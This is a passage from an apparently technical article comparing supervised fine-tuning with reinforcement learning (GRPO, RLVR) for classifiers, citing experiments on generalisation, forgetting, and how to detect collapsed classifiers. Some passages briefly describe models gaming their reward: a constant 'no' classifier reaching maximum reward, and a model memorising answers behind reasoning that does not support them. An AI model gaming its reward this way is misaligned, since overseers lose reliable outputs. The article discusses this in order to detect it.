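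Chu, Wang and Huang also tested TWGuard on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations in a different language. Its F1 was 0.645, down from 0.965 on the Taiwanese test. The base rate explains almost none of this drop. Unsafe prompts are about as common in ToxicChat as in TWGuard's training data, and if TWGuard had kept the recall and false-alarm rate it had on Taiwanese prompts, its F1 at that base rate would still be about 0.96. The unfamiliar input, and perhaps different labelling rules, must account for most of the drop. TWGuard still did better than the model it started from, which scored 0.538.

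*Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* compares SFT and GRPO under two changes of input. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,600 low-quality scans of twentieth-century documents, 100 from each of 16 classes such as letters, budgets and invoices. They tested it on 1,002 newer documents from the same classes. In a separate experiment, they replaced the images with text extracted by software. The table gives accuracy in percent.

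| Training data | Test data | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scans | Old scans | 85.6 | 77.5 |
| Old scans | Modern documents | 94.2 | 96.2 |
| Old scans | Extracted text | 60.6 | 52.5 |
| Extracted text | Extracted text | 81.9 | 71.3 |
| Extracted text | Old scans | 43.8 | 25.0 |

The GRPO model classified about 20 more of the 1,002 modern documents correctly than the SFT model did. Both models scored higher on these documents than on the old scans, so this is only a mild test of performance on unfamiliar input. The SFT model still scored higher when the input changed from images to text or from text to images. Switching from images to text lowered each model's score by 25 points. When the switch was from text to images, the GRPO model's score fell more than the SFT model's.

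Unstable training probably limited GRPO's performance. During training on all 16 classes, the model began to write its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could no longer improve the answer. A stricter format reward did not stop this. The model also sometimes wrote its reasoning outside the required tags or copied it after the answer. Many answers from the model trained on text and tested on images were unreadable because they lacked tags, which partly explains why its accuracy was only 25%. The problem did not appear in a run with ten classes, where GRPO matched SFT.

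The gap on old scans is also less certain than it looks because the test set may be small. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 160 images, which would make SFT's lead 13 images.

A larger experiment suggests why SFT can do worse on unfamiliar images. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models on 100 classes of everyday objects, with 100 photographs of each. They tested the models on ordinary photographs, on drawings and other artistic versions, and on photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

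| Training | Ordinary photographs | Artistic versions | Misleading photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| SFT | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 |
| SFT without hard images | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 |

GRPO beat ordinary SFT on both kinds of unfamiliar image, but SFT beat GRPO once Lu, Feng and colleagues removed the hard images from its training data. An image counted as hard if the starting model misnamed it in all eight attempts. Only 13.5% of the images were hard, but they produced much larger gradients than the others. Training only on hard images raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7 points and lowered it on artistic versions by 14.

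In GRPO, hard images form zero-variance groups, which provide no learning signal. This slows learning on difficult cases, but it may also keep a model from fitting details that do not carry over to new data. Any protection was incomplete, since GRPO's accuracy on artistic versions dropped sharply between steps 300 and 400 and ended almost six points below the starting model's.

Removing hard examples would be risky for a rare class. All the classes in this experiment were the same size, and the filter lowered the score on ordinary photographs by about two points. If the model starts out wrong on nearly every example of a rare class, the filter removes most of that class from training.

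### New classes

The researchers studying document classification also trained models on only ten of the 16 classes and tested them on the other six. The researchers varied which labels the prompt offered, to separate a model's ability to recognise a document from its ability to follow the instructions.

| Test documents | Labels offered | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trained classes | Those 10 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
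| 6 new classes | Those 6 | 43.2 | 78.7 | 48.4 |
| 6 new classes | All 16 | 18.2 | 58.3 | 33.9 |
| 10 trained classes | The 6 new ones | 76.8 | 9.8 | 54.5 |

In the last row, the list of permitted labels left out the correct one, so a model that followed the prompt would score zero. The SFT model still gave the correct label from its training for 77% of the documents. It could recognise a memo, but it no longer limited its answers to the permitted labels. Adding GRPO after SFT only partly fixed this, and the model began to invent labels such as "appendix".

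GRPO's advantage over SFT is much larger on new classes than on modern documents. But the results do not include the untrained model, so GRPO's 78.7% on new classes could mostly reflect an ability that the original model already had and SFT damaged. The GRPO model also reasoned before answering, while the SFT model did not. Without this reasoning, the GRPO model's accuracy on the six new classes fell to 58.3%, partly because it often stopped using the required format.

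### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

The document researchers connect their result to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became a common summary of how the two methods differ. That study tested models on a card game, in which they combine four numbers to make 24, and on finding a route through city streets, but not on classification. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

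On the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT lowered it to 3.4%. On the text version of navigation, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Such a steep fall suggests that the SFT model kept using its old set of answers, much as the document classifier did.

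In these experiments, reinforcement learning followed an initial stage of SFT. Without that stage, every run on the card game failed because the original model's rambling answers could not earn useful rewards. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule. The models could also try again after the checking program responded to their answers. In the card game, training with up to ten checks improved success under the new rule by 6.0 points, whereas training with one check improved it by only 0.5. The one-check result is more relevant to a readmission classifier, which gets one attempt.

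Three later studies, also on tasks other than classification, show when the pattern holds. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave models a full description of ten linked yes-or-no variables and asked for a probability. Each question was about what observing one variable implies about another, what would happen if someone changed a variable, or what would have happened if a variable had been different.

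In models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, RLVR beat SFT on the first two kinds of question, and when the test questions were of a different kind from the training questions. SFT did better on the third kind at every model size when training and test questions were of the same kind. In the model with 3 billion parameters, RLVR had no advantage. Before training, this model attempted the calculation but rarely succeeded, and after RLVR it mostly stated an answer without calculating.

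The SFT models in this comparison answered without reasoning. When asked to reason, the 32-billion-parameter model with no further training beat its SFT version on the first two kinds of question. Some of RLVR's advantage therefore came from the model's existing ability to reason, which the SFT models were not using.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that a model can earn nearly all the available reward and still learn little that carries over to new problems. They trained models on as few as eight mathematics problems and recorded the step at which the reward first came within 1% of its maximum. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 55 steps and gained 10.8. The Llama model's correct answers often came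 after reasoning that did not support them, which suggests it had memorised the answers.

The models differed in many other ways, but an experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports the explanation. They fine-tuned a Llama model on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. Its reward then rose for longer, and it improved more on new problems. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not help when the model had only eight problems to learn from. The content of the supervised examples therefore affected generalisation.

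A readmission classifier that always answers "no" also reaches its maximum reward early, so an early plateau is a reason to check what the model has learned. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the training answers were wrong, but this finding is unlikely to carry over to yes-or-no tasks. If 70% of the labels in each class of discharge notes were wrong, the reward would favour the wrong answer in both classes.

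Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with a simpler method that uses the same checking program to select correct answers sampled from the original model, then fine-tunes the model on them. Models trained with either method therefore reason before answering, which removes one of the usual differences between the two. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and report a result such as a count or a sum.

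GRPO was 8 to 11 points more accurate than the simpler method on three sets of training problems, although only the simpler method's settings were tuned. Sampling new answers from the improved model in three rounds closed about 30% of the gap on one set. GRPO's advantage is clear on problems like the training ones, but the test on longer and harder problems is inconclusive because 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' answers there hit the length limit and were counted as wrong.

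Chaudhry also tested the idea that GRPO does better because it ignores problems where every attempt gets the same result. Removing those problems from the simpler method's training data did not help. This does not contradict the image experiment, where SFT used the true labels and did best when it kept the easy examples. In Chaudhry's test, the model could learn only from its own successes, so problems it never solved already had no influence on training.

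Training only on correct answers can make the imbalance worse for a rare class. Suppose a model is right in 25% of its rollouts on readmission notes and 90% of its rollouts on the others. With eight rollouts on each of the 1,000 notes, it produces 200 correct "yes" answers and 6,480 correct "no" answers. Only 3% of the new training set would be "yes", compared with 10% of the original labels.

### Why SFT may forget an earlier task

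A model can also lose accuracy on data it used to handle well. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) explains how SFT could cause this in classification even if every label is correct. In the paper's mathematical model, several words can express the same class. For example, "yes", "likely" and "readmitted" could all mean readmission, and the classifier outputs whichever word has the highest score.

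SFT trains the classifier to copy the word the labeller chose, while reinforcement learning rewards any word for the right class. For the same policy and input, both methods move the class scores in the same direction. The reinforcement learning step equals the SFT step multiplied by the probability the policy gives the correct class, as in the simple policy with one bias and one feature.

The methods differ in how they change the scores of words within a class. Suppose a class has $M$ possible words, and the labeller uses word $a$ for a share $\rho(a)$ of its examples. Starting from a model with no preference among these words, one average SFT step of size $\eta$ shifts the word's weights, apart from any change along the direction that determines the class, by

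$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho(a)-\frac{1}{M}\right)\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average input of the new task. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients causes no such shift.

For example, suppose a model has learned to predict readmission and now trains on notes from a heart ward. The ward's staff always write "readmitted" for patients who return but use many phrases for those who do not. SFT connects "readmitted" with the features that all heart-ward notes share. Because the support for "no" is split among many phrases, "readmitted" can get the highest score on a heart patient's note even when the evidence favours "no". The same error can appear on similar notes from the earlier task.

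Liang and colleagues prove that SFT makes errors of this kind on both tasks for some period of training, while reinforcement learning makes none. They also simulated eight tasks in sequence. When updates averaged over very many inputs, SFT forgot earlier tasks at every learning rate and reinforcement learning forgot nothing. This gap disappeared when labellers used all the words for a class equally often or when each task's inputs averaged zero. With 25 inputs per task, reinforcement learning also made errors, but fewer than SFT.

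The result depends on strong assumptions. The classifier is linear, writes a single token and has no reasoning to learn, and the same rule determines the correct class in every task. Even in this setting, SFT's errors disappear with enough training in small steps. The proof also requires the labeller's preference for its favourite word to be stronger in one class than in the other, which rules out an ordinary dataset that always uses "yes" for one class and "no" for the other. The two classes are equally common in every task, so the theory does not cover a model that forgets a class because that class has become rare.

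### When a collapsed classifier looks stable

A collapsed classifier, which gives the same answer for every input, can seem perfectly robust if researchers measure robustness by how far a score drops on new data. Suppose a hospital changes the layout of its notes while the base rate stays at 10%. A constant model that always answers "no" is still 90% accurate, but a detector that uses the text of the notes may miss evidence that has moved to another part of the note. If the base rate then falls to 1%, the constant model's accuracy rises to 99%.

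A partly collapsed model can benefit too. Zhou and colleagues' readmission model had an estimated accuracy of 78% when trained with balanced batches and 80% when trained without them. If each version kept its recall and false-alarm rate at a hospital where 5% of patients return instead of 22%, accuracy would be about 86% with balanced batches and 93% without. The version trained without them would appear to adapt better, although it would still find fewer than half as many readmissions as the other.

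This problem can be detected by comparing recall for readmission with the false-alarm rate. If a model's answers do not depend on the notes, it flags the same share of patients who were readmitted as of those who were not, so the two rates are equal. Both are 0% for a model that always answers "no", 100% for one that always answers "yes", and 20% for one that flags a random fifth of patients. Balanced accuracy is 0.50 in all three cases. The detector has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, so its answers do depend on the notes. With many classes, the equivalent check is whether the model uses a label more often on members of that class than on everything else.

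Measuring recall on a rare class requires enough examples of it. A random sample of 1,000 notes at a base rate of 1% contains about ten readmissions. If the model finds six of them, its true recall could plausibly be between about 26% and 88%. A hospital can estimate recall more precisely by testing the model on several hundred past readmissions. It can then measure the false-alarm rate on a random sample of other patients and use the odds formula to calculate precision at its own base rate, as long as the notes in each group resemble those the model will be used on.
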